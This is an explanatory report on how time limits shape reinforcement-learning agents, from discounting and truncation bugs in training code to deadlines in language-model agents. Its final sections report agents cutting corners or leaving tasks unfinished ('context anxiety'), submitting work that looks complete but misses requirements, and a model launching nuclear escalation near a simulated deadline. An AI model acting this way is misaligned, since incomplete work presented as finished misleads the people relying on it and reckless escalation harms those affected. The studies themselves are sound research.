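The curves are almost indistinguishable over short delays but lead to different choices over long ones. Suppose the agent can have 10 units now or 11 units five steps later. If it learns from full returns, the later reward is worth 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, so it waits. If both rewards are 80 steps further off, they are worth 10 × 0.20 = 2 and 11 × 0.15 = 1.65, so it chooses the sooner one. The stranger's offers produce the reverse pattern, with impatience when the rewards are near and patience when they are far off. The bootstrapping agent waits in both cases, because under exponential discounting, delaying both rewards equally doesn't change which is worth more.

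Designers can also build hyperbolic discounting into an agent, as Fedus and colleagues did by combining value estimates learned with many different values of γ. They tested the agent in Pathworld, where it chooses between paths and longer paths lead to larger rewards. The agent trained without any hazard, but in the evaluation each episode had its own hidden hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution. When the agent's hyperbolic curve matched that distribution, it estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single γ. A fixed time limit doesn't create uncertainty about the hazard, so hiding the limit doesn't produce a hyperbolic curve.

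### Three agents on the same grid

Pardo and colleagues' grid experiment shows what one-step bootstrapping does when the agent cannot see the clock. The goals are again worth 50 and 20, each move subtracts 1 from the return, and the agent has three steps. But it now has one table of values for the whole episode instead of one for each step. It starts in a random cell, and reaching a goal ends the episode.

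Next to a goal, the missing clock does no harm. Moving into the goal earns 50 − 1 = 49 or 20 − 1 = 19, and the episode would stop there anyway. Everywhere else, the agent may have one, two or three moves left, so after about two thirds of its moves it adds the value of the next cell, and after the other third it adds nothing. Its estimate for a cell settles at

v(s) = 2/3 · (−1 + γ · v(s′)) + 1/3 · (−1),

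where s′ is the best neighbouring cell. With γ = 0.99, this simplifies to −1 + 0.66 · v(s′). Two steps from the large goal, the estimate is −1 + 0.66 × 49 ≈ 31.3, and three steps away it is about 19.7.

The estimates start to go wrong four steps from the goal. The agent can never reach the goal from there in three moves, yet its estimate is about 12, because it is based on the estimate for a neighbouring cell that sometimes leads to the goal. Pardo and colleagues call this leakage of value to states that are out of reach.

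The table extends their formula to cells further out and compares the result with the values for a time-aware agent and an agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping. The bootstrapping agent still counts the value of the last cell when time runs out, so it learns as if there were no limit. The figures leave out the smaller goal.

| Steps to the goal worth 50 | No clock | Time-aware, three moves left | No limit |
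|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 | 43.1 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0 | 41.7 |

The agent that cannot see the clock heads for the closest goal, whether or not it can get there in time. If that goal is four or more steps away, the agent loses 3 units of reward on three moves and doesn't reach it, whereas standing still would have lost nothing. The time-aware agent stands still when it cannot reach a goal in time, and the agent that learns as if there were no limit heads for the most rewarding goal.

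The same agent looks both too patient and too impatient, because it chases rewards it cannot reach but also sharply reduces the value of distant rewards. By the formula, it would leave an adjacent 20-unit goal for the 50-unit goal only if the large goal were at most three steps away, and even at three steps the estimates are close, at 19.7 for the large goal and 19 for the small one. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, an agent should pass up the small goal for the large one from as far as 23 steps away. The policy is therefore wrong both for the three-step task and for a task without a limit.

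The agent could have avoided this failure without a clock by learning to move toward a goal from any cell within three steps of one and to stand still in all the others. An agent that follows this rule from the start never runs out of time on the way to a goal. The confusion arises in training, when random moves take the agent through the same cells at different times. As Pardo and colleagues note, an agent that learns from full returns avoids the leak, because no recorded return from four steps away includes the goal's reward. Of the two curves, only the full-return weight reaches zero, at a delay of T steps.

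### What the missing clock costs on standard tasks

Pardo and colleagues also used the PPO algorithm on simulated robot-control tasks to compare agents that were given the remaining time with agents that were not. The conference version of their paper gives 19 tasks, while another version gives nine. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, except in one task with a limit of 50. Each agent trained from ten random starting points.

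With γ = 0.99, the agents without a clock often kept up at first and then stopped improving, as in two-legged walking. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to the agents' progress. A beginner falls over long before the time limit, so the limit hardly affects its learning. As it improves, it reaches the limit more often, and situations that look alike start to produce very different returns.

With γ = 1, the gap was wider, and training without a clock often failed completely. In the hopping task, the agent without a clock learned to stay in place and collect the small reward for remaining upright. It never learned to lunge at the end of the episode, which requires knowing when the episode will end.

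The pole-balancing task shows the confusion most clearly. The time-aware agent's value estimate fell as time ran out, but the estimate of the agent that couldn't see the time stayed flat, at what Pardo and colleagues describe as an average. Once an agent can keep the pole upright, step 10 looks much like step 990. If each step earns 1 unit and γ is 1, the true value falls from 1,000 on the first step to 1 on the last. On every step, an agent that can't see the time would estimate 500.5, the average return, if it learned from full returns, and 1,000, the true value at the start of the episode, if it learned by one-step bootstrapping. PPO blends estimates based on different numbers of future steps, so its flat estimate should lie somewhere between the two.

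The same arithmetic helps explain why a lower γ makes the problem harder to notice. With γ = 0.99, the true value starts near 100 and stays above 90 until about 230 steps before the end, so a flat estimate is fairly accurate for more than three quarters of the episode.

These experiments are good evidence that hiding the clock damages learning, at least with PPO. They are weaker evidence about patience, because Pardo and colleagues measured scores and value estimates rather than choices between sooner and later rewards. The two curves are still predictions based on an assumption about how often each state comes up. The results from the queue of cars suggest that agents behave less predictably in practice than the curves imply. Without a clock, the agents could only learn a fixed mix of queuing and overtaking for each position, and they settled on different poor mixes depending on the random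 starting point of training.

### Clues that give the time away

Leaving the time out of an agent's input doesn't always hide it. Pardo and colleagues mention the distance a robot has travelled as one clue. A robot that always starts in the same place and moves at a steady speed can tell the time from its position, although it will get the time wrong if it starts halfway along the course. In some tasks, the agent rarely sees the same state at two different times, so little aliasing occurs. In others, such as Atari games with a five-minute limit, the agent hardly ever reaches the limit.

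An agent can also keep time itself. If the limit never changes, counting the steps since the start is as good as seeing how many are left. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) adapted a timing task from neuroscience to study how agents do this. It reports that agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, developed units that worked as counters. Agents without such memory also solved the task by using their own movements, which the study compares to stigmergy, the use of traces left in the environment as a form of memory.

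*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) trained agents to watch a video frame by frame and mark intervals of two to five steps, far shorter than a 1,000-step episode. Both this study and the 2019 study rewarded agents for keeping time. They show that agents can learn to time intervals, but an agent rewarded for walking may never learn to count to 1,000. The 2019 study leaves open how its findings apply to tasks where timing is necessary but isn't the main goal.

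Designers can test whether an agent's input lacks relevant information. Allen and colleagues train two value estimates with different degrees of bootstrapping and measure the gap between them, which they call the λ-discrepancy. They prove that the gap is zero if the input contains everything relevant and almost always above zero in a broad class of tasks where it doesn't. For the pole-balancing agent with γ = 1, the estimates from full returns and one-step bootstrapping would differ by nearly 500 units. Designers can't tell from the gap what is missing, since a hidden clock and a hidden obstacle could produce the same one. But training a recurrent agent to reduce the gap often improved performance on difficult tasks and never worsened it.

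When the time limit varies between episodes, counting steps helps an agent only partly. Suppose each episode is equally likely to last any number of steps from 1 to 100. An agent that has counted 50 steps knows that the next one has a 1 in 50 chance of being the last, and after 90 steps the chance is 1 in 10. It should grow more impatient as the episode goes on, without the sudden change that a known deadline brings. If instead every step has a 1% chance of ending the episode, counting doesn't help, and the agent should be as impatient on step 90 as on step 1.

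## How training code that treats a time limit as an ending shortens an agent's outlook

The agents described so far faced real deadlines, whether or not they could see them. But when a robot is meant to walk indefinitely, the time limit is only a truncation, which cuts the training episode short without ending the task. If the training code treats the limit as a termination, the robot learns to expect no reward after it.

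### One update at the time limit

On an ordinary step, an agent that bootstraps moves its value estimate towards a target of r + γv(s′), where v(s′) is its estimate for the next state. After a fall, the target is just r. If the time limit stops the episode, s′ is worth as much as it would be mid-episode, so the target should still be r + γv(s′), but faulty code uses r.

Suppose walking earns 1 unit per step, γ is 0.99, and the task has no natural end. Every state is then worth 100 units, so the correct target at the time limit is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The faulty update leaves out the future reward and uses a target of 1, as if the agent had fallen over.

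Code can also make the opposite mistake and add γv(s′) after a fall, so that the agent learns to expect rewards that never come. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the most common bug in computing returns. Its sample check for the bug requires the target at every step marked "done" to equal the reward alone. That is right if only terminations are marked "done". If time limits are marked the same way, the check rejects correct targets at those steps and accepts ones that wrongly leave out γv(s′).

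### The missing value

Let n be the number of rewards the agent will still collect before the limit, counting the one on the present step. The return without a limit splits into two parts:

G = (R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁) + γⁿ(Rₙ + γRₙ₊₁ + γ²Rₙ₊₂ + …)

The first bracket contains the rewards before the limit. The second is the return from the last state of the episode, S_T, and its average is v(S_T). The value of the present state is therefore

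v(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿv(S_T)].

Faulty code leaves out the last term. Pardo and colleagues write it as γ^(T−t) v(S_T), because in their numbering T − t rewards remain at step t. For the walking robot, the loss depends on how close the limit is:

| Rewards left before the limit | Return up to the limit | Missing value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 90.4 |
| 69 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
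| 100 | 63.4 | 36.6 |
| 300 | 95.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | less than 0.01 |

An agent without a clock can't learn a separate value for each row, so the loss spreads over the whole episode. With one-step bootstrapping, the hidden limit acts as the extra discount factor of 1 − 1/T derived earlier, so the walking robot values every state at 1/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T)). This is about 91 units with a limit of 1,000 steps, 67 with a limit of 200 and 34 with a limit of 50. These figures are also the agent's effective horizon in steps, which would be 100 if the code were correct.

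When rewards are negative, the fault makes the future look better than it is. If every step gives a reward of −1, an endless task is worth −100, but an agent trained under a 50-step limit values it at about −34. Such an agent underestimates the harm of delay and may look unhurried.

### A habit that outlasts the limit

Suppose the robot at the fork can take a small coin worth 1 on the spot or a large coin worth 3 five steps away. It trains in five-step episodes, though the designer intends it to work without a time limit. Episodes start at the fork and at random places along the corridor, and γ is 0.99. With faulty one-step targets, the large coin is worth 3 × (0.99 × 0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.93 at the fork, so the robot learns to take the small one. With correct targets, the large coin is worth 3 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 2.85, so the robot learns to walk to it.

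If the designer removes the time limit and deploys the robot, the robot still takes the small coin, because its observations never included the limit. It behaves like an agent with a δ of about 0.79, although the designer set γ to 0.99. Only further training would change its choice.

Adding a clock to the robot's input doesn't solve the problem if the code still treats the time limit as an ending. The robot would then learn to exploit the deadline, as Hopper did by leaping forward just before time ran out.

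### Partial-episode bootstrapping

Partial-episode bootstrapping fixes this by still counting the estimated value of the last state when time runs out. That estimate acts as an end value, like the one described earlier for machines that outlive the deadline, except that the agent learns this one.

In the fork example, the trip from the fork to the large coin takes more than the five steps an episode allows. The robot can still learn what the trip is worth because episodes that start further along the corridor reach the coin, and bootstrapping passes its value back to the fork. If every episode started at the fork, the robot would never reach the coin. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states widely because bootstrapping needs reliable predictions of what comes after the limit.

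PPO, the algorithm they used for their robots, needs one change. It judges each action by its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's value estimate predicted. To calculate advantages, PPO uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the error in each one-step prediction, e = r + γv(s′) − v(s). It then adds up the errors from the present step to the end of the episode:

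A = e₀ + γλe₁ + (γλ)²e₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the last error in a truncated episode keeps its γv(s′) term. The sum of errors still stops there because the next record belongs to a new episode.

If the walking robot correctly values every state at 100, the last error should be 1 + 99 − 100 = 0. If the code omits the 99, which is the discounted value of the next state, the error is 1 − 100 = −99. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this error lowers the advantage of the action taken ten steps earlier by about 54, and of the action taken fifty steps earlier by about 5. PPO would make those actions less likely, even though the robot was walking normally.

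A third kind of stop also occurs in training code. The program collects experience in batches, and a batch may end in the middle of an episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents routines for calculating advantages on graphics processors, handles each case separately:

| What follows the step | Value added for the next state | Later errors that count |
|---|---|---|
| The episode continues | γv(s′) | those in the same episode |
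| Termination | none | none |
| Truncation | γv(s′) | none |
| The batch ends but the episode continues | γv(s′) | none |

The code must also use the right s′. Many simulators reset automatically, so the state they return after a time limit may be the first of the next episode. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.common* offers two modes, one that resets on the same step and one on the next. Code written for one mode can therefore read the last state from the wrong place when the simulator uses the other.

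Another remedy is to extend episodes beyond their nominal limit, as *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does, until the missing part of the return is too small to matter. If rewards never exceed r_max in size, the part missing after k extra steps is at most r_max × γᵏ/(1 − γ). For the walking robot, keeping the missing part below 1 unit takes 459 extra steps per episode. Bootstrapping needs no extra steps but relies on the agent's own predictions.

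Those predictions can be too optimistic. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) presents a method that estimates a robot policy's performance from recorded episodes. The method gives states in a timed-out episode the most pessimistic value by default, but bootstrapping makes that value more optimistic if a later state also appeared in a successful episode. The method consistently did best on the paper's measure of success and worst on its measure of failure, and the paper attributes both results to bootstrapping.

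### Short training episodes and long tests

Pardo and colleagues tested partial-episode bootstrapping by training agents in short episodes and evaluating them in episodes of up to a million steps. They trained the one-legged Hopper and a two-legged walker with γ = 0.99 and ten random starting points for each method. The description of the experiment gives a training limit of 300 steps, although the paper's introduction gives 200 for Hopper. For comparison, they also trained standard PPO with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. In both tasks, PPO with partial-episode bootstrapping significantly outperformed standard PPO.

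The scores in this experiment were discounted sums, so anything after the first few hundred steps barely affected them. A better sign of a long outlook is that Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, even though in training it had never hopped for more than a few seconds without a reset.

In the Infinite Cube Pusher task, which has no natural end, the agent controls a ball that pushes a cube to a target. Each time the cube arrives, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the target moves to a new random position. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. Pardo and colleagues report that the agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard agent.

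This experiment comes closest to testing patience, because success depends on reaching one target after another and training episodes rarely included more than one. Under the faulty code, an agent has little reason to leave the ball well placed for the next push. But the experiment measured only the number of targets reached, so it can't distinguish poor preparation for later targets from generally poor pushing.

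### Old time-outs in the replay buffer

Many agents use experience replay, which means they store their experience in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward, the next state and a mark for whether the episode ended. A record that marks a time limit as an ending is misleading from the start and becomes less representative as the agent improves, whereas a record of a real ending, such as a fall, stays accurate however the agent later behaves.

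Suppose an untrained agent wanders through a maze without finding the goal, and each episode stops after 200 steps. A buffer holding 100,000 of these steps contains 500 false endings, each recorded where the agent was when time ran out. Once the agent can reach the goal within the limit, it stops adding false endings, but it keeps learning from the old ones until newer records replace them, which takes longer with a larger buffer.

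Pardo and colleagues tested this on the Difficult Gridworld, a maze that Zhang and Sutton used in 2017 to show that a badly sized replay buffer can harm learning. The start and goal were fixed, each step carried a penalty of 1, and episodes stopped after 200 steps. The agent used Q-learning, chose a random action 10% of the time, and was trained with 30 random seeds for each buffer size. (The paper is inconsistent about discounting, with none in the text but γ = 0.99 in the figure caption.) With standard code, performance fell quickly as the buffer grew. The agent learned much faster with partial-episode bootstrapping, and buffer size then made almost no difference.

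Each step in the maze gives a reward of −1, so code that treats a time-out as an ending makes running out of time look better than it is. A time-out far from the goal produces a target of −1, when the true return from the remaining journey might be −40. Much of the harm that Zhang and Sutton found in large buffers therefore came, at least in this maze, from how the code handled the time limit.

Replay also makes the correction harder to program. PPO uses its experience immediately and then discards it, so it can calculate v(s′) once, when the episode stops. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns from a replay buffer and may reuse a record much later, after both the value function and the policy have changed. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), who trained legged robots with SAC in *Bridging the Gap*, therefore store the last state before the reset, mark endings and time-outs separately, and recalculate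 the state's value whenever the algorithm samples the record.

The time-out correction, better-calibrated exploration, and targets that span several steps together brought SAC up to PPO's performance on seven legged robots. Sabatini and colleagues did not report a separate test of the correction, so we can't tell from their results how much it contributed.

### Two signals in place of one

For years, the standard software made this mistake easy to make. Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, gave the agent's code a single signal, "done", when an episode needed resetting. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programmers didn't know about it. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial", a search for guides to deep Q-networks, which combine Q-learning with a neural network. It found that only one of the four handled time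 limits correctly.

Gym 0.26 and all versions of Gymnasium replace "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The foundation considered hiding the extra information inside "done" but rejected the idea because old code would have kept running and ignored that information. Programmers can still combine the two signals to decide when to reset the environment, but if they also use the combined signal to calculate targets, the code again treats a time limit as an ending.

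The opposite error is also possible. According to Towers and colleagues, Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper always reports truncation. If a designer uses it for a real deadline, code that handles truncation correctly will count rewards from after the deadline, which the agent can never collect.

Popular libraries began distinguishing time limits from true endings at different times. Stable-Baselines3 corrected its replay-based algorithms in July 2021 and its algorithms that learn only from fresh experience in a later release. Another release blocked combining the correction with a memory-saving option because of a bug. In April 2023, RL Baselines3 Zoo, a companion collection of training settings, stopped adding the time to the agent's input in two families of robot-arm tasks, on the grounds that the new replay buffer should handle time-outs.

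The fault lasted longer in other code. In August 2024, a reply to a GitHub question from hexonfox (2024) explained that Stable-Baselines3 had fixed a mistake in OpenAI's older Baselines code, but the PPO version in CleanRL, a library of compact implementations, still had it. The PPO code in Mava, a library for training several agents together, didn't separate the signals either, but sash-a (2024), one of its developers, pointed out that none of the environments then in use had truncation.

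*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for replay-based algorithms. Errors still turn up in unusual settings. A user of RLlib, another widely used library, reported in *PPO bug* that the library's PPO code ignored rewards on the last step of an episode when λ was 0. MatthewCWeston (2026) submitted a fix in January that also corrected the bootstrapping of truncated episodes in that setting.

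### When the fault does little harm

Independent tests disagree about how much the correction matters. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues compared more than 50 design choices by training over 250,000 agents. They tested time-limit handling on five simulated robots, including Hopper, with a limit of 1,000 steps. Correct handling had no apparent effect on performance, which they thought was probably because the limit was so long. They concluded that large limits need no special treatment. A reply in the GitHub discussion *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, about the library PureJaxRL, also suggests that the correction usually makes no significant difference. The discussion includes a warning that the correction would double the size of the stored observations.

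In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found that the correction brought significant improvements with the same limit. They used TD3, a replay-based algorithm, and averaged ten runs per experiment. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that reach the limit more often than the others. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot with PPO in episodes of 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. The correction raised the robot's total reward by about 10 to 20% and reduced the error in its value estimates.

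Both 2020 studies included HalfCheetah, so a difference in tasks can't fully explain their disagreement. They also used different algorithms, simulators and scoring methods. Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged performance over the whole of training, which gives less weight to late gains. The correction should produce late gains, since agents seldom reach the time limit early in training.

The improvements at 1,000 steps are also unlikely to come mainly from a longer outlook. With γ = 0.99, the fault shortens the effective horizon only from 100 steps to about 91, which would change few choices. Inconsistent targets are a more likely cause. For the walking robot, about one target in a thousand would be 99 units too low, with no way to predict which one. Rudin and colleagues similarly explain that the value function can predict a fall but not a time-out it has no information about.

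A smaller γ further reduces the effect on an agent's outlook. Sabatini and colleagues use γ = 0.97 for SAC, which gives an effective horizon of 33 steps, and a faulty limit of 1,000 steps would shorten that by only about one step. The fault also matters little if most episodes end naturally. Josh00-Lu (2024), who proposed the correction for CleanRL, reported large gains in a swimming task where time-outs are more common than natural endings, and less obvious gains where natural endings are more common. Josh00-Lu said larger experiments might be needed to confirm this.

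As with a real deadline, the lost value changes a choice only if it reverses the ranking of the options. With a limit of 50 steps and γ = 0.99, the robot at the fork values the large coin at about 2.58 instead of 2.85 and still goes right. If the same coin were 40 steps away, the robot would value it at about 2.01 with correct code, but with the faulty code it would value it at 0.89 and take the small coin.

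## Deadlines and budgets in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. A program gives the model a task, carries out the action the model writes, such as a web search or a message to another agent, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts it for the next action. Like the robots described so far, the agent has a limited run, but it usually has no input that counts down the remaining steps. Its information about its limits comes from text, and several limits may apply at once.

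### What plays the part of the deadline

| Limit | How the agent can tell what is left | What usually happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turns or tool calls | By counting those already in its input | The program stops the agent |
| Output tokens | By estimating the length of its own text | The response breaks off |
| Context window | By estimating the length of its whole input, or from a figure the program supplies | The run stops, or the program shortens the record and continues |
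| Wall-clock time | Only from a time stamp or countdown in its input | The run stops |
| A date or final turn in the task | By comparing it with the current date or turn | The scenario ends |

The context window is the largest amount of text a model can take in at once, including its own earlier output. When the window fills up, some programs replace the older text with a summary so the agent can continue. Filling the window is then a truncation, and an agent that rushes to finish before that happens is treating an interruption as the end of the task.

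Wall-clock time is the hardest limit for a language model to track because the model's next input looks the same after a slow reply as after a fast one. This is state aliasing again, except that a language model may have read at the start how long the episode will last.

### The budget an agent believes it has

An agent acts on its estimate of how much time or budget it has left, and that estimate may be wrong. Saying that a model "believes" it has a certain budget means only that it states such an estimate or that its choices are consistent with one.

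An agent that does not discount should buy one of the 1-unit machines described earlier only if more than ten steps remain. If the agent has 20 steps left but estimates 8, it keeps its unit and misses a profit of 1.0. If it has 8 left but estimates 20, it buys and loses 0.2. The first mistake looks like impatience and the second like patience, although δ is 1 in both cases.

An observer who knows the true deadline can still make this error. If they saw the first agent turn down a machine when 20 steps remained, they would rule out the deadline as the reason and have to conclude that the agent's δ was below about 0.93.

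### Negotiating against a clock

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested what happens when agents know their deadline but not how much time has passed. Two copies of the same model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had to agree on seven terms, including salary, holidays and location. Each had a private table showing how many points every option was worth. Their interests clashed on some terms, while a trade could benefit both on others. Either side could also reject the deal and take an outside offer worth 4,500 points.

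The negotiators had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. This limit covered the time spent generating text plus the time it would take to speak each message at 150 words per minute. All agents read the total limit at the start, and in one of the two conditions every message also came with a countdown, such as "137 seconds left". The table shows how many of 100 negotiations in each cell ended in a deal when both sides were GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

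| Time limit | Total limit only | With countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0 | 8 |
| 300 seconds | 1 | 33 |
| 360 seconds | 11 | 56 |
| All limits | 12 of 300 | 97 of 300 |

The countdown hardly changed the agents' first offers or the length of their negotiations, but it made them accept offers more readily. The combined value of first offers differed by 0.2%, and negotiations averaged 627 words without the countdown and 634 with it. For the same time limit and the same payoff to the recipient, the odds of acceptance were about 6.4 times higher with the countdown.

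When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a length of time, agents using the same model reached a deal in 98 to 100% of negotiations, and in the five that failed one side had chosen its outside offer. The time limits were also long enough for a deal. Without a countdown, the agents exchanged 6.7 messages on average under limits averaging 300 seconds, or one message every 45 seconds. At that pace, about five messages fit into 240 seconds. Five turns were enough for a deal 99% of the time, but none of the 100 negotiations with a 240-second limit and no countdown produced one. Sehgal and colleagues treat this comparison with caution, because under a turn limit the agents also don't need to estimate elapsed time, and long messages use up no more of the limit than short ones.

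An observer who didn't know about the time limit would call the agents without a countdown patient, because they kept holding out for better terms. The countdown made agents settle even though it didn't change how many points any deal was worth, so time preference is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the experiment doesn't measure time preference, because holding out brought only a chance of a better offer, and the choice therefore also depended on what each agent expected from the other.

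The countdown mattered most when time was short but still long enough to reach a deal. Without the simulated speaking delay, it raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 0% to 3% with a 15-second limit, from 1% to 84% with 30 seconds, and from 83% to 96% with 60 seconds. With two minutes or more, nearly every negotiation succeeded with or without the countdown.

Results for other models were less consistent. Only five of ten model configurations showed a statistically significant gain. GPT-4.1 rose from 44.7% to 72.0%, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off stayed at about 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never closed more than 3.7% of its deals, which is too few to tell whether the problem was poor timekeeping or poor bargaining. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of private reasoning per message and sent only two or three messages before time ran out. In a second, harder negotiation,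 GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached at most 5% with a countdown and 0% without one.

### Replacing the countdown

A countdown tells the agent how much time is left and also reminds it that a deadline exists. Sehgal and colleagues tried several ways of separating these two effects. In one, each message carried a note that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency, but the note didn't give the time left. Agents made more deals with this note than with the countdown, although when each time limit was considered separately, the difference was statistically significant only at 360 seconds. The note appeared from the first turn, when the deadline was still minutes away, so the agents were responding to a cue that did not depend on the time left.

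Two further tests in May 2026 used three models. In one, the agents saw the total time limit on every turn but not how much time was left. In the other, they were told to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves before acting. Each test had its own comparison runs because the models' success rates had drifted since the first experiments. The figures are percentages of negotiations that ended in a deal.

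| Model | Limit stated once | Limit repeated | Countdown | Limit stated once (second test) | Own estimate | Countdown (second test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own estimates than with the true countdown. It could already act on the time limit but rarely did so until the prompt told it to keep track. The same instruction hurt GPT-5-mini. Even without the speaking delay, it cut the share of deals that model closed from at least 95% to between 21 and 60%, depending on the time limit.

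These experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show why one instruction helped one model and hurt another. Sehgal and colleagues also had no human negotiators for comparison, and people who heard the limit only once might lose track of it too.

### Stopping with room to spare

The negotiators acted as though they had more time than they did. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports the opposite mistake. Cognition had rebuilt Devin, its software-writing agent, around a new model from Anthropic.

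As Claude Sonnet 4.5 approached the limit of its context window, it began to summarise its progress and became more decisive about finishing. This could be useful, but the model also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of context left. Cognition called the behaviour "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise.

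Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop this, so the developers repeated them at the end. They then found that it worked better to enable a version of the model with a 1-million-token window and cap its use at 200,000 tokens. After the model has used 150,000 tokens, 50,000 remain before the program steps in under either arrangement, but with the larger window the model has reason to estimate that 850,000 remain. Cognition reports that the model then behaved normally.

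The remedy changed only the apparent budget, so it worked as a false clock, which later experiments use deliberately. If the model had cut corners because it disliked waiting for results, a larger apparent budget should have made no difference. The episode therefore suggests a deadline effect caused by a wrong estimate of the budget.

Cognition's account is a developer's observation. Cognition published no counts of unfinished tasks and no controlled comparison between the two windows, and the version with the larger window may have differed in other ways. The account covers one model from September 2025, and Anthropic has released several since, so it is not evidence about how current Claude models behave.

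The remedy also has a drawback, because it hides the real limit as well as the false one. With 850,000 tokens apparently remaining, a model has little reason to save its notes before it reaches the real limit of 200,000. Cognition had its own system for summarising the record, which it needed because the model's own notes sometimes left out important details.

### A nuclear crisis with and without a deadline

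A deadline can also be part of the story in the prompt. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a stated deadline, and the other nine had none, although they stopped after 40 turns at most. The table covers the eighteen games between different models and leaves out the one game each model played against itself.

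| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where the use of tactical nuclear weapons began at 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. GPT-5.2's highest score per game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one deadline game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the nineteenth, which the simulation's rule for random accidents turned into all-out war.

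This resembles the driver who overtakes only when time is running out. A side that will lose at the deadline has little to lose by gambling, and the simulation doesn't penalize it for the devastation after the last turn. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. A constant time preference would not by itself explain why a model holds back for 18 turns and then attacks.

The sample is small, however. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random among its twelve games against other models, the four games without a deadline would have been all wins or all losses about 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 also faced Claude Sonnet 4 in three of the four games without a deadline but only three of the eight with one, and Claude Sonnet 4 won every game it played without a deadline.

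Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so games with and without them differed in what was at stake. In one deadline game about the survival of a regime, the existential framing and the time pressure appeared together in GPT-5.2's written reasoning as possible sources of bias. Playing the same crisis with and without a deadline would help separate the effect of the deadline from that of the stakes. This would still reveal little about time preference, because the models never chose between a smaller gain sooner and a larger one later.

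### Handing in work that only looks finished

Agents can also stop early in cases where no one has shown that a limit is the cause. *Polished but Unresolved* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that submit answers that look complete but miss important requirements. The study mainly used Qwen3-14B, an open model, on travel-planning tasks in which the agent looks up information and then writes an itinerary that must satisfy fixed constraints.

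They hypothesised that an internal state, which they call "late-stage pressure", pushes the model towards submitting. They looked for it in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to distinguish moments just before a premature submission from moments before a sound submission and moments when the agent kept working on unmet requirements. Given one moment before a premature submission and one contrasting moment, the probe scored the first higher about 92% of the time.

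Chen and colleagues then altered the hidden states directly. At moments when a premature submission was likely, the model continued working 28% of the time without intervention. Shifting its hidden states away from the pressure state raised this to between 35 and 41%, depending on how they calculated the shift. Shifting them toward the pressure state lowered the quality of the plans but hardly changed how often the model continued.

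Adding text had a much larger effect. A list of unmet requirements raised the share that continued to 70%, a list of possible next steps to 78%, and both together to 87%. Part of this increase is unsurprising, since the added text showed the agent what was still wrong.

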